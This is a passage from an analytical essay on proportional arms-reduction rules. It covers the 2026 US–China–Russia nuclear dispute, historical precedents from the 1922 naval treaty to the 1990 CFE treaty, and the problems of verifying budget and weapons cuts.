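An equal-amount reduction is not a serious option here, because a cut of 600 warheads each would leave China with none. The last column matters only if American planners expect to face Russia and China at the same time, as some evidently do. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Трамп выступил за переговоры России, Китая и США по вооружениям* that American officials did not rule out a nuclear build-up to face both in April 2025.

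### The nuclear dispute of 2026

The three governments have been arguing about these rules since New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. President Trump wants a new agreement that includes China. He turned down President Putin's offer to keep to the old limits while the two countries negotiated, as Daryl Kimball reports in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Trump repeated his call for three-way talks when President Xi visited Washington in September. He has also suggested that the three countries halve their military budgets.

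China has answered that the two largest nuclear powers, the United States and Russia, must go first, and its officials speak of the two countries' "special and primary responsibilities." Inforos' *США должны продемонстрировать свою приверженность ядерному разоружению* reports that in November 2025 foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called the demand that China join the talks unfair, unreasonable and unfeasible at this stage. China's 2025 white paper on arms control proposes instead that all five permanent members of the UN Security Council promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Critics object that nobody could enforce such a promise.

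Trump gave a more specific version of the Chinese position on the morning of the Shenzhen summit. He told Fox News that China was ready to stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). He added that a country needs only about ten, but that a cut of this size was "a hard thing" for him. His word is the only evidence for the offer. If the offer is real, its effect would depend on whether Russia made the same cut. If both countries gave up 2,000 weapons, the United States' position against its two rivals combined would barely change, but if it cut alone, it would have little more than half of their total.

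Russia's position has shifted with the format of the talks. According to Kommersant, in 2020 Moscow regarded talks with Washington alone as the most realistic kind. Russian officials have also pressed for Britain and France to join any wider negotiation. Both countries resist because their arsenals are smaller, which is much the same reason China resists. The argument is stronger for them than for China, whose arsenal is projected to far exceed either of theirs even after the increases they have announced.

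The parties do not use the same numbers. Trump said the United States has about 4,000 warheads, Russia 3,800 and China 400 to 500, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump, Putin and Xi conclude historic trilateral talks in China*. These figures may differ from the usual estimates partly because some counts include retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. Trump also predicted in November 2025 that China would catch up in four or five years, but at 100 new warheads a year, it would need more than forty years to reach 5,000. China also has more ground-based missiles with conventional warheads than the United States or Russia, and Kommersant suggests that a future agreement may have to cover strategic non-nuclear weapons as well.

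Counting launchers might make a common ceiling easier to accept. *From declaration to feasibility*, published by the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), considers a voluntary promise by the United States, Russia and China to stay below 700 deployed missiles and bombers, the figure in the expired treaty. The arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis thinks China would be unlikely to pass this limit even if it loaded a missile into every launcher it has. China could therefore join without cutting anything or accepting a lower limit than the others. The United States and Russia would avoid a new race against each other, but the promise would do little to slow the growth of China's arsenal. ECFR also warns that the promise could become unstable without formal verification.

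### What the Shenzhen summit agreed

Trump, Xi and Putin met for about 80 minutes in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, in the first summit between the three countries' leaders. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a statement that Reagan and Gorbachev had adopted in 1985. They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

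Trump, Xi and Putin did not agree to cut or freeze any arsenal, choose a ratio or open treaty negotiations. They also set no date for the dialogue. Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration had no ambitious goals and that nobody would have to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi said the three governments would keep coordinating at the working level.

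Xi called for the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons, which is long-standing Chinese policy. He also proposed regular high-level exchanges and a crisis communication mechanism, as Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. The Arms Control Association noticed that his published statement did not repeat China's demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. The omission could signal flexibility, but Xi may also have wanted to keep the meeting friendly as its host, and no Chinese official has withdrawn the demand.

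Even the promise of talks is a modest change. China and the United States last held formal talks on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China then broke them off over American arms sales to Taiwan. China, the United States and Russia already discuss nuclear matters with Britain and France in a forum that has met since 2010 without producing any limits.

By December 2026 no two-way or three-way negotiations had begun. Kimball proposes that the five governments first freeze the size of their nuclear forces and promise not to add warheads to existing missiles and bombers, while Washington and Moscow work on a successor to New START. A freeze would not require the United States and Russia to cut first, and it would stop the Chinese build-up that worries Washington. But it would also fix the ratio at more than eight to one, the part China has least reason to accept unless American and Russian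 cuts soon follow.

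## Proportional limits that governments have proposed or signed

In 1922, five naval powers signed a treaty that fixed a ratio between their battle fleets. American and Soviet leaders proposed equal percentage cuts in 1932, 1973 and 2025, but none of these took effect. The two Cold War alliances argued for fifteen years over rival rules for limiting their forces in central Europe before they agreed on common ceilings in 1990.

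### The Washington Naval Treaty

By 1921 the United States and Japan were building expensive new battleships, and Britain, whose large fleet was ageing, expected to have to do the same. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that all three stop. They would scrap capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) until the American, British and Japanese fleets stood in the ratio 5:5:3. The delegates could not agree on how to compare the quality of ships, so they counted tons. The treaty, which appears in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), set these limits:

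| | United States | British Empire | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships (tons) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Aircraft carriers (tons) | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |

Japan began the talks with about 55 per cent of American strength in capital ships, so 60 per cent was close to the existing ratio. The Japanese navy wanted 70 per cent. Katō Kanji, the delegation's chief naval aide, thought that war with the United States was inevitable and that Japan had to prepare for it as thoroughly as possible, because American industry could build warships without end. Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō drew the opposite conclusion from American industrial power. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, he saw that a treaty would also shrink the American fleet and make it less of a threat to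 Japan. American codebreakers were reading Japan's telegrams during the talks, so the American negotiators knew that Tokyo would settle for 60 per cent.

Keeping to a ratio was difficult because ships can only be scrapped whole. Japan refused to give up the *Mutsu*, which was new. The delegates let Japan keep it in exchange for scrapping more old ships and, to maintain the ratio, allowed the United States to finish two nearly complete battleships and Britain to build two new ones (Naval Gazing, 2018).

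The United States gave up about 30 capital ships, 13 of them still under construction. American naval spending fell from about $650 million in the 1921 financial year to about $330 million in 1923 and stayed below $400 million for the rest of the decade. Japan's naval budget roughly halved by the middle of the 1920s. Some of these cuts would have happened anyway as the navies returned to peacetime strength. But the Americans and Japanese had large building programmes under way when the conference met, and the treaty ended them.

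### Why Japan accepted three-fifths

Japan accepted a smaller fleet partly because Britain and the United States also promised to build no new bases or fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. The ban covered the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. It did not cover Hawaii, or Singapore, which lies west of the treaty's line. Japan accepted the same ban on Formosa (now Taiwan), the Kuriles and several other island groups.

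A fleet fighting far from its bases cannot easily refuel or repair damage, and it must leave some ships behind for other duties. If these problems kept 40 per cent of American tonnage out of a battle near Japan, each side would have 315,000 tons there. Japan could therefore be fairly safe at home with the smaller fleet, while the United States remained safe behind Hawaii.

### Competition moves to cruisers and carriers

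The treaty let each country build as many cruisers as it liked, provided that none exceeded 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than 8 inches. All five navies soon built cruisers up to these limits, though some would probably have preferred smaller, cheaper ones. Britain and the United States tried to extend the ratio to cruisers at a conference in 1927 and failed. Britain wanted many small ships to protect its trade routes, and the United States wanted fewer, larger ones.

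The treaty also limited carrier tonnage, but the US Navy notes that most navies were far below that limit, while they had nearly reached the one for battleships. Each country could also convert two capital ships that it would otherwise have scrapped into carriers of up to 33,000 tons. The United States and Japan both did so, and the converted ships fought in the Pacific in the Second World War. Carriers of less than 10,000 tons did not count toward the limit, and Japan designed one to qualify for this exemption.

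Such substitution reduces the savings from a limit but does not eliminate them, because a 10,000-ton cruiser cost much less than a 35,000-ton battleship. In a further treaty signed in London in 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and all five powers agreed not to lay down replacement capital ships until the end of 1936 (text reproduced in NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*).

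The London treaty allowed Japan about 70 per cent of American tonnage in destroyers and an equal tonnage in submarines. Many officers and nationalists still saw it as a surrender, and a gunman shot the prime minister who had approved it. After the army seized Manchuria in 1931, Japanese governments grew less and less interested in cooperating with the Western powers. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty. At a last conference in London it demanded a common ceiling in place of the ratio, and when the Americans and British refused, it walked out. The limits expired at the end of 1936. Japan then began the battleship *Yamato*, nearly twice the size the treaty had allowed.

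### Hoover's one-third cut

The Washington and London treaties covered only navies, but the World Disarmament Conference, which the League of Nations opened at Geneva in February 1932, was supposed to cover all armaments. When it had made little progress by June, President Herbert Hoover tried to rescue it by proposing a general cut of nearly one-third. Gibson (1932) presented the plan in *Declaration by Mr. Gibson (United States of America)*, starting from the premise that the world's armaments had grown up in relation to each other and that "such relativity should be preserved".

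| Forces | Proposed cut |
|---|---|
| Armies | One-third of all troops above a "police component" |
| Battleships | One-third of the number and tonnage in the naval treaties |
| Aircraft carriers, cruisers and destroyers | One-quarter of treaty tonnage |
| Submarines | One-third of treaty tonnage, and at most 35,000 tons per country |
| Tanks, bombers, large mobile guns and chemical weapons | Abolition |

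Hoover included the police component because some military needs do not shrink when a rival disarms. After the First World War, the victors had allowed Germany 100,000 soldiers for about 65 million people, which they considered enough to keep order at home. Hoover proposed to allow every country the average number of soldiers per person for Germany, Austria, Hungary and Bulgaria, with extra for colonies. Because the allowance depended mainly on population, governments could not increase it by exaggerating their needs.

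However, the formula did not preserve the ratio between whole armies. At the German rate, a country of 40 million people would have a police component of about 62,000. If it had 500,000 soldiers, it would lose a third of the 438,000 above that component and keep about 354,000. Germany had no soldiers above its police component and would lose none, so the ratio between the two armies would fall from 5:1 to about 3.5:1. France had about 40 million people and the largest army in western Europe, and it would also have had to scrap tanks and heavy guns that Germany was not allowed to own. Hoover wanted both to preserve the existing ratios and to strengthen defence against attack, but for France these aims conflicted.

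The American army would also have lost no men because it was already below its police component, Hoover (1932) explained in his *White House Statement on Instructions to the United States Delegation*. He estimated that the plan would save the United States about $2 billion over ten years, mostly from ships, and the whole world $10 to $15 billion. In July, John Simon, the British foreign secretary, told Parliament that nobody could reliably estimate how much either Hoover's plan or the British government's own would save Britain, according to Hansard (1932), the parliamentary record.

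### Who objected at Geneva

The plan divided the conference. Italy accepted it in full, to cheers, and Germany objected only that it was too moderate. Eight smaller states accepted the cut in armies on condition that the Americans clarify how the plan would treat police components and trained reserves (Papers Past, *Disarmament*, 1932). Reserves mattered because a country with conscription could cut its serving troops and still recall large numbers of former soldiers in a war.

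Britain objected to the naval cuts. In a telegram three days before the announcement, Gibson had warned Washington that an early version of the cruiser cut would be "highly unpalatable to the British". The British already thought they had too few cruisers, and they would have to scrap some while the United States, which had not yet built all the ships the treaties allowed, could go on building. The final plan reduced the number of large cruisers the Americans could have, but it still measured cuts from treaty limits instead of existing fleets.

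The British counter-proposal, which the League of Nations printed as *Statement of Views of His Majesty's Government in the United Kingdom* (1932), would have cut battleship tonnage by making the ships smaller.

| Plan | Battleships | Maximum size (tons) | Total (tons) | Cut (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing limits | 15 | 35,000 | 525,000 | |
| Hoover | 10 | 35,000 | 350,000 | 175,000 |
| Britain | 15 | 22,000 | 330,000 | 195,000 |

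The British plan ends with fewer tons, but only after every existing ship has worn out and a smaller one has replaced it, whereas Hoover's would have started immediately. The Spectator's *News of the Week* rejected the government's claim that its plan achieved as much disarmament. Britain did have a difficulty, though, because its navy had to be in several distant places at once, and fifteen small ships can do that better than ten large ones. It also wanted to keep light tanks, to make up for its small army, and bombers for use in its colonies.

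France refused for a different reason. It wanted a promise of help before it disarmed, and Hoover's plan did not mention one. No sea separated France from Germany, which had invaded it twice since 1870 and, according to French intelligence, was already rearming in secret. The State Department (1932) reminded Gibson that the French had said publicly that they wanted this promise and that Britain, from whom they most wanted it, had refused.

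TIME's *Hoover not Outhoovered* describes how Britain and France outmanoeuvred Gibson until he gave up in July. According to TIME, delegates had also heard a plan earlier in Hoover's presidency for all great powers to disarm by the same fraction, and nearly all of them said nothing when asked for their opinions. Historians disagree about who did more to defeat the 1932 proposal. Earlier accounts blamed France, but Davies (2004) argues in *France and the World Disarmament Conference of 1932-34* that British hostility was decisive and that France later conceded more than any other power.

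Germany left the conference the same month because the other powers would not recognise its equal right to arms. It returned after they accepted the principle in December, but Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. Britain then proposed a common ceiling of 200,000 soldiers for most continental armies, which would have doubled the German army and cut the French one. France agreed on condition that a four-year trial of inspections came first. Hitler withdrew Germany permanently that October and rearmed openly, and the conference adjourned in June 1934 without agreeing any limits on weapons.

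### The Soviet budget proposal of 1973

Each government at Geneva had something to defend when ships, soldiers and guns were counted. In 1973 the Soviet Union proposed a simpler formula, asking the UN General Assembly to call for a 10 per cent cut in the military budgets of the Security Council's five permanent members, with part of the savings going to developing countries. *Reduction of military budgets* (1988), in the United Nations Disarmament Yearbook, notes that similar ideas had come before the Assembly in the 1950s and 1960s.

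The Assembly adopted the proposal on 7 December by 83 votes to 2, with 38 abstentions. The voting record, in the UN General Assembly's *Reduction of the military budgets of States permanent members* (1973), is less encouraging than the total:

| Permanent member | Vote |
|---|---|
| Soviet Union | For |
| China | Against |
| United States | Abstained |
| United Kingdom | Abstained |
| France | Abstained |

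Only one of the five governments that would have had to make the cut supported it. All fifteen members of NATO abstained. Most of the votes in favour came from countries that would have cut nothing, many of which could hope to receive some of the aid.

Few Western governments believed the official Soviet figure. A state that hides most of its military spending can cut a tenth of the amount it admits to while barely reducing its total. China had fought the Soviet Union on their border in 1969 and regarded it as a serious threat, so it had little reason to trust a Soviet disarmament offer. China also spent far less than either superpower and did not accept that all five should make the same percentage cut.

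The UN General Assembly passed a companion resolution by a wider margin, 93 votes to 2 with 26 abstentions. It asked the Secretary-General for an expert report on budget cuts. A year later, one of the Assembly's committees approved a follow-up, again with two votes against but only 13 abstentions. Governments agreed more readily to study military budgets than to reduce them. None of the five carried out the proposed cut as part of a joint agreement, and the proposal turned into a long technical effort to define and compare military spending.

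### Fifteen years of talks in Vienna

In October 1973, NATO and the Warsaw Pact began talks in Vienna on reducing their forces in central Europe, an area covering East and West Germany, the Low Countries, Poland and Czechoslovakia. The Pact, which had more soldiers there, offered cuts by equal numbers or equal percentages. NATO wanted a common ceiling, which would have required larger cuts from the Pact. Confusingly, NATO's delegates described these unequal cuts as "proportional". According to *Limiting Conventional Forces in Europe* (Bowman, 1985), the Pact argued that the existing balance was satisfactory and that NATO was trying to gain an advantage, while NATO replied that the imbalance was the cause of the danger.

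Geography made NATO more suspicious of equal cuts. Soviet troops who left Germany would move back about 600 km, while American troops would move about 6,000 km, across an ocean. NATO therefore first asked the Soviet Union to withdraw a tank army of 68,000 soldiers and 1,700 tanks in return for the withdrawal of 29,000 American soldiers without their equipment. In 1975 it also offered to withdraw 1,000 American nuclear warheads and some aircraft and missile launchers, but the Pact still did not accept.

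The Pact eventually agreed to a common ceiling of 900,000 soldiers for each alliance, including 700,000 in ground forces. The main dispute remained unsettled because the two sides could not agree on how many soldiers the Pact already had.

| Whose count | Pact soldiers in the area | Cut needed to reach 900,000 | Percentage cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pact | 987,300 | 87,300 | 9 |
| NATO | 1,162,000 | 262,000 | 23 |

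The Warsaw Pact could reach the ceiling with a modest withdrawal by its own count, but NATO's count would still put it about 175,000 soldiers above the ceiling. Part of the gap came from differing definitions, under which NATO counted some 80,000 Polish troops that the Pact left out. A discrepancy of about 50,000 Soviet soldiers, more than four divisions, was harder to explain. Pact delegates called the whole dispute over troop counts artificial. In the 1980s they proposed that the Soviet Union withdraw 20,000 soldiers and the United States 13,000 before the two sides agreed on the figures, which would have left the size of the remaining cuts open.

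Bowman, an American air force officer, thought NATO would be better off without the agreement. He argued that tanks and aircraft mattered more than the number of soldiers and that NATO needed more troops. The talks closed in February 1989 without reducing either side's forces.

### The 1990 treaty

New talks began a month later and took only twenty months, mainly because the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted to reduce the burden of the armed forces on a failing economy. In December 1988 he had announced that he would cut them by 500,000 soldiers and 10,000 tanks without waiting for NATO. The negotiators also counted weapons instead of soldiers, over an area from the Atlantic to the Ural Mountains. This made it harder to escape the limits by moving a division into the next country.

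The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which 22 states signed in November 1990, allowed each alliance 20,000 tanks, 30,000 other armoured vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. Blackwill and Thomson had proposed the same tank ceiling three years earlier. The Soviet Union, which had by far the most weapons to give up, accepted much deeper cuts than NATO.

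Before the signing, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply. It also transferred some army units to the navy and claimed that they no longer counted, until other governments forced it to back down. Even so, the parties destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons by the end of 1995. Military spending in Europe also fell steeply, but the end of the Cold War would have caused much of that decline without a treaty.

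The balance that the ceilings were meant to keep had disappeared by then. The Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991 and the Soviet Union in December. Russia inherited a limit of 6,400 tanks, while NATO could still have nearly 20,000, and several of Russia's former allies soon wanted to join NATO. In 1999 the parties signed an updated version of the treaty with limits for individual countries. NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and formally withdrew in November 2023, while it was at war in Ukraine. NATO members then suspended their participation.

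### Trump's offer to halve defence budgets

On 13 February 2025, President Trump told reporters that he wanted to meet Xi and Putin and propose that all three countries cut their military budgets in half. He gave no baseline date, definition of military spending or means of checking. By SIPRI's estimates for 2024, the cut would have looked like this:

| | Budget ($ billion) | After a 50 per cent cut ($ billion) |
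|---|---|---|
| United States | 997 | 499 |
| China | 314 | 157 |
| Russia | 149 | 75 |

The three would have saved about $730 billion a year, more than a quarter of the world's military spending, but each would have become weaker relative to countries that did not cut. The European members of NATO spent $454 billion in 2024, about three times as much as Russia. If Russia had halved its budget and they had not, they would have spent about six times as much. China's spending would also have fallen relative to that of Japan, India and Taiwan.

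Putin called the suggestion a good idea. He said Russia and the United States could each cut by half and that China could join later if it wished. China would gain a great deal if only the other two cut, because its budget would go from less than a third of the size of the American budget to almost two-thirds. Chinese officials nevertheless declined to take part. They defended their budget as limited and necessary for national security and suggested that the United States, as the largest spender, should cut first.

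Nobody drafted an agreement, and all three governments had plans that conflicted with a cut. Russia was spending heavily on the war in Ukraine, China was raising its budget every year, and the Trump administration later asked Congress for a larger budget. It is unclear whether Trump meant the figure of one half seriously. Since no talks followed, the episode is little evidence of whether the three could have agreed on a ratio.

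### Why some limits lasted longer than others

Disputes over the ratio did the most damage in the 1930s. Germany would not accept permanent inferiority at Geneva, and Japan left the Washington system because it wanted equality. But Japan had accepted almost the same ratio for over a decade. Its government had changed far more than the naval balance, which suggests that governments accept a ratio only while their leaders want the agreement. Similarly, Soviet leaders resisted unequal cuts to Warsaw Pact forces in the 1970s but accepted much larger ones under Gorbachev.

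Leaving some weapons uncounted seems to reduce a treaty's benefits more often than it makes the treaty fail. The cruiser competition was costly, but it led the naval powers to set further limits, and the weapons behind the Urals did not prevent the destruction of thousands of others. Disagreement over the count was more harmful, because it blocked the Vienna talks for years after the two sides had agreed on a rule.

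The proposals of 1973 and 2025 failed for political reasons before anyone could test the ratio. Neither came with preparation or a sacrifice that the proposer had visibly accepted, and both had propaganda value even if the other side refused. Both also applied to budgets, whereas the two treaties that governments signed limited ships and weapons. This is only weak evidence against budget limits, because the budget proposals also came when the main rivals had little wish to cooperate.

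Five cases are too few to show how often proportional limits succeed. These are well known partly because they were ambitious or failed dramatically, and a different selection might look more or less hopeful. None was an equal percentage cut that rivals carried out, so they don't show how such a cut would work in practice. The two treaties also followed major changes in world politics, so it is difficult to separate their effects from what would have happened anyway.

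A few cases can still refute a claim that something never happens. Japan signed a treaty in 1922 that left it with a smaller fleet than its main rival, so states sometimes accept an unequal ratio. The Soviet Union gave up a large lead in tanks in 1990, so rivals can agree on a ratio other than the existing one. In both years, the state that could have kept or gained the advantage chose to save money instead.

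## Verifying a reduction when rivals have reason to hide

Rivals that agree on a cut need to verify that the others have made it, and limits on military budgets are among the hardest to verify. Yet Soviet diplomats made more than 20 proposals to cut military budgets in the two decades after 1948, according to Becker's RAND paper *Soviet Proposals for International Reduction of Military Budgets* (1977). In 1964 they claimed that budget cuts were the least complicated way to slow the arms race, because each government could choose its own cuts and none would have to reveal how its forces were organised.

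Western governments replied that nobody can check a cut that reveals nothing. When the Soviet Union proposed its 10 per cent reduction in 1973, the British delegate Donald Maitland dismissed it as "arbitrary and unverifiable deductions from an unknown quantity".

### What inspectors would have to check in a budget

The first difficulty is establishing what a budget includes. An American delegate pointed out in 1964 that the Soviet texts used "military budgets" and "military expenditures" interchangeably, although a government can pay for much of its military through other ministries. The Soviet Union published only a single total each year, so outsiders could not tell what the total left out.

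In 1958 the French delegate Jules Moch suggested that financial experts first compare the main powers' budgets and agree on one layout for all of them. Soviet diplomats answered that the League of Nations had spent years on such studies without preventing a world war. The Soviet Union did sometimes offer inspection, as in a 1955 proposal that would have given an international body free access to records of military appropriations. But by the 1960s it would accept such terms only as part of complete disarmament.

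UN experts took up Moch's task after 1973 and reported in 1974 and 1976. The Soviet expert endorsed the first report, but his government did not support the second, which dealt with measuring and reporting military spending. The work led to a standard form, adopted in 1980, on which governments can list their spending on personnel, operations, equipment, construction and research. Reporting is voluntary, and nobody audits the figures.

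Converting budgets into one currency causes more disagreement. Suppose a soldier costs $60,000 a year in one country and $10,000 in another at the market exchange rate. Two identical armies of 100,000 soldiers then appear to cost $6 billion and $1 billion. Converting by purchasing power, which adjusts for local prices, would bring the two figures closer together. But consumer prices are a poor guide to the price of a submarine, and few governments publish what they pay for weapons.

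During the Cold War, the CIA estimated what Soviet forces would have cost at American prices. The Heritage Foundation's *Assessing Defense Spending* concedes that this overstated the Soviet effort, especially the cost of soldiers, but cites the CIA's view that the error was too small to change the overall comparison. The CIA also made estimates in roubles, which it roughly doubled in 1976, mostly because it had been wrong about Soviet prices rather than because it had found new tanks or missiles.

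A proportional reduction avoids part of this problem. If each government cuts its budget by a tenth in its own currency, the ratio between the two budgets stays the same at any fixed conversion rate. Negotiators need a conversion rate to set a common ceiling or to cut both budgets by the same amount, and governments may also want one to judge whether the existing ratio is acceptable. But they should not measure the cut in dollars, because a fall in the exchange rate could then look like disarmament.

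Rivals need to agree on the rate of military inflation. Suppose a government raises its military budget by 6 per cent and reports that military prices rose by 8 per cent, so it can claim a real cut of about 2 per cent. If prices actually rose by 4 per cent, real spending rose by about 2 per cent. The true rate is hard to establish because weapons change. When a new fighter costs twice as much as the one it replaces, part of the increase is inflation and part pays for a better aircraft.

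A government can also evade a reduction by moving military research to a civilian agency. With a military budget of 100, it could move 10 units of rocket research to its civilian space agency and report a 10 per cent cut without weakening its forces. To catch this, an inspector would have to examine the space agency too, and perhaps universities and private firms.

Becker concluded that limits on spending require more information than limits on weapons, since satellites and other remote sensors cannot detect most spending. He still saw advantages in limiting spending. In *Prospects for agreement to limit Soviet and American military expenditure*, Becker (1977) told Congress that SALT I, the first treaty on strategic arms, had not reduced what either superpower spent on strategic forces. Small cuts may be possible without any verification. At the end of 1963, Washington and Moscow coordinated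 modest reductions in their budgets, although each had apparently planned its cuts for other reasons.

### How much China and Russia spend

Estimates of Chinese military spending in 2024 show how widely the starting figures for a reduction can differ. The last column compares each estimate with SIPRI's figure of $997 billion for the United States.

| Estimate | China ($ billion) | US spending as a multiple of China's |
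|---|---|---|
| China's announced budget | about 231 | 4.3 |
| SIPRI | 314 | 3.2 |
| US Defense Department, low | 330 | 3.0 |
| US Defense Department, high | 450 | 2.2 |

China's announced budget leaves out items that SIPRI tries to add, such as the paramilitary police and some military research. Other analysts estimate higher totals. Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute put Chinese spending at $711 billion for 2022, close to the American budget, partly by adjusting for lower Chinese prices.

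If China cut its announced budget by a tenth, it would save $23 billion. That is 7 per cent of its total spending by SIPRI's estimate and 5 per cent by the Defense Department's high estimate, while the United States would give up a full tenth. On the high estimate, American spending would fall only slightly relative to China's, from 2.2 to 2.1 times as much. The greater danger is that China's hidden spending could grow while its announced budget shrank.

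The main dispute over Russian military spending is about prices. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, put the 2024 total at about $146 billion at the exchange rate but $462 billion by purchasing power. The higher figure slightly exceeds what all of Europe spent at exchange rates, but that comparison adjusts Russian prices and not European ones. With both sides measured at exchange rates, the European members of NATO outspent Russia three to one, though this doesn't account for how cheaply Russia can recruit soldiers and make shells. Russia has also had banks lend to its arms manufacturers, which keeps some of the cost of the war out of the budget.

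### Counting weapons under New START

Missile silos, submarines and bombers are large and take years to build, and satellites can photograph them. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in April 2010, set common ceilings on such weapons:

| Weapons | Limit for each country |
|---|---|
| Deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers | 700 |
| Warheads counted on them | 1,550 |
| Missile launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not | 800 |

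Even these counts depended on agreed rules. The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry, and did not cover short-range weapons or warheads in storage.

The two governments gave every missile and bomber an identification number and exchanged a full list twice a year. They also notified each other when weapons moved or changed status, and had sent more than 25,000 such messages by early 2023. Each could make up to 18 inspections a year at short notice, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places such as storage sites. A satellite can count silos but not the warheads on a missile, so inspectors chose a missile, and their hosts opened its nose and let them count the warheads, which stayed under covers. This let the inspectors check the number against the Russian or American declaration without learning how the warheads were made.

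The treaty was due to expire on 5 February 2021. The Biden administration and Russia extended it for five years, although some American experts wanted a shorter extension with conditions, as CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* recounts. Inspections had already stopped because of the pandemic, and they never resumed. In September 2022 Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit, and the United States declared 1,420.

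In February 2023, a year after the invasion of Ukraine, President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. Russia stopped sending data and refused inspections, but said it would respect the numerical limits. The United States then withheld its own data. Until the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, each side had to rely on its intelligence services to judge whether the other was observing the limits.

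Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't*, describes New START after its suspension as a "hollow shell". He wants a new treaty with Russia that focuses on inspections and information exchange instead of numerical limits. He thinks formal agreements between hostile states are useful when they solve a pressing military problem and defence officials help to negotiate them. Such a treaty would save little money directly, but each side could plan for the forces its rival actually had instead of assuming the worst. It would also provide an agreed baseline for later cuts, which the negotiators in Vienna lacked for fifteen years.

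Albertson's proposal faces an old objection from Moscow. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* traces it to the first talks on nuclear weapons in 1946, when the Americans wanted controls before disarmament and the Soviets wanted disarmament before controls. In 1961 the Soviet diplomat Valerian Zorin accepted strict checks on weapons that states were giving up but rejected any on the weapons they kept. His colleague Semyon Tsarapkin compared the Americans to people arguing about how to store a bearskin while the bear was still in the woods. Soviet officials used to call inspections without reductions espionage, so Russia might want something in return for accepting them.

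### Deeper cuts leave less room for hidden weapons

Suppose two rivals agree to hold 100 missiles each, and one hides ten more. It then has 110 against 100. If they agree to hold ten each and one hides ten more, it has 20 against 10. In the simplest ratio form of the contest success function, the cheat's chance of winning would be 0.52 in the first case and 0.67 in the second. If the exponent *m* is 3 rather than 1, so that a lead in arms counts for more, the chances would be 0.57 and 0.89.

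A side that hides *h* weapons on top of an agreed level of *n* gains a lead of *h*/*n*. If inspectors could safely overlook 100 missiles when each side had 1,000, they can overlook no more than one when each side has ten. A few weapons are also harder to find than many. The table assumes that a cheat keeps each hidden missile at a separate site and that inspectors visit sites at random.

| Missiles allowed on each side | Hidden missiles that give a lead of a tenth | Share of sites to visit for a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one |
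|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 2 per cent |
| 100 | 10 | 21 per cent |
| 10 | 1 | 90 per cent |

A cheat who put all ten missiles in one warehouse would make the second case as hard as the third, but one visit or one informer could then expose all of them.

In 1960 Jerome Wiesner, an engineer who later became President Kennedy's science adviser, built a disarmament plan on the idea that better inspection lets rivals safely cut to lower levels. He proposed that they begin with modest reductions and modest inspection and increase both together. At first inspectors would search only part of each country, chosen unpredictably, and the area would grow until it covered the whole country. He hoped this would satisfy both the Soviets, who feared wide inspection while they still had weapons to protect, and the Americans, who feared secret Soviet forces.

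Wiesner suggested that each side should at first keep a few hundred well-protected nuclear missiles. By his calculation, an attacker would need about 1,000 missiles of the accuracy he assumed to reduce a force of 200 to ten. Inspectors would almost certainly notice a secret build-up of that size. At the time, estimates of past nuclear production based on physical evidence alone were uncertain by 50 to 500 large weapons, so he did not want states to give up their last missiles until they had much more confidence in inspection.

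His figures depended on missiles that missed their targets by a mile, and modern ones are far more accurate. But weapons that are hard to destroy still reduce the need for perfect verification. Small budget cuts also reduce that need, because they leave large budgets in place, and $20 billion of secret spending matters less against a budget of $300 billion than against one of $30 billion.

### When openness helps an attacker

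Even if better inspection makes deeper cuts safe, a state may refuse it because it could show a rival where to attack. In 1955 President Eisenhower tried to reduce the fear of surprise attack by proposing that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft fly freely over their territory and exchange plans of their military establishments. The United States already had the bombs to attack Soviet nuclear forces but lacked accurate information about where those forces were. As SIPRI points out, Eisenhower's "Open Skies" plan would have supplied that information, so Moscow had good reason to refuse.

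Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, build a general theory on this conflict. They begin by pointing out that a state can always admit inspectors, who with enough access would reveal any cheating at once. Fear of cheating therefore cannot by itself explain the lack of agreements, and something must stop states from granting that access.

In their model one state may build new arms while the other watches it and can respond with arms of its own, sanctions or war. Both could save those costs by making a deal in which the first state promises not to build and the second rewards it with concessions. Without the model's discount for future payoffs, the promise is credible if

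[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

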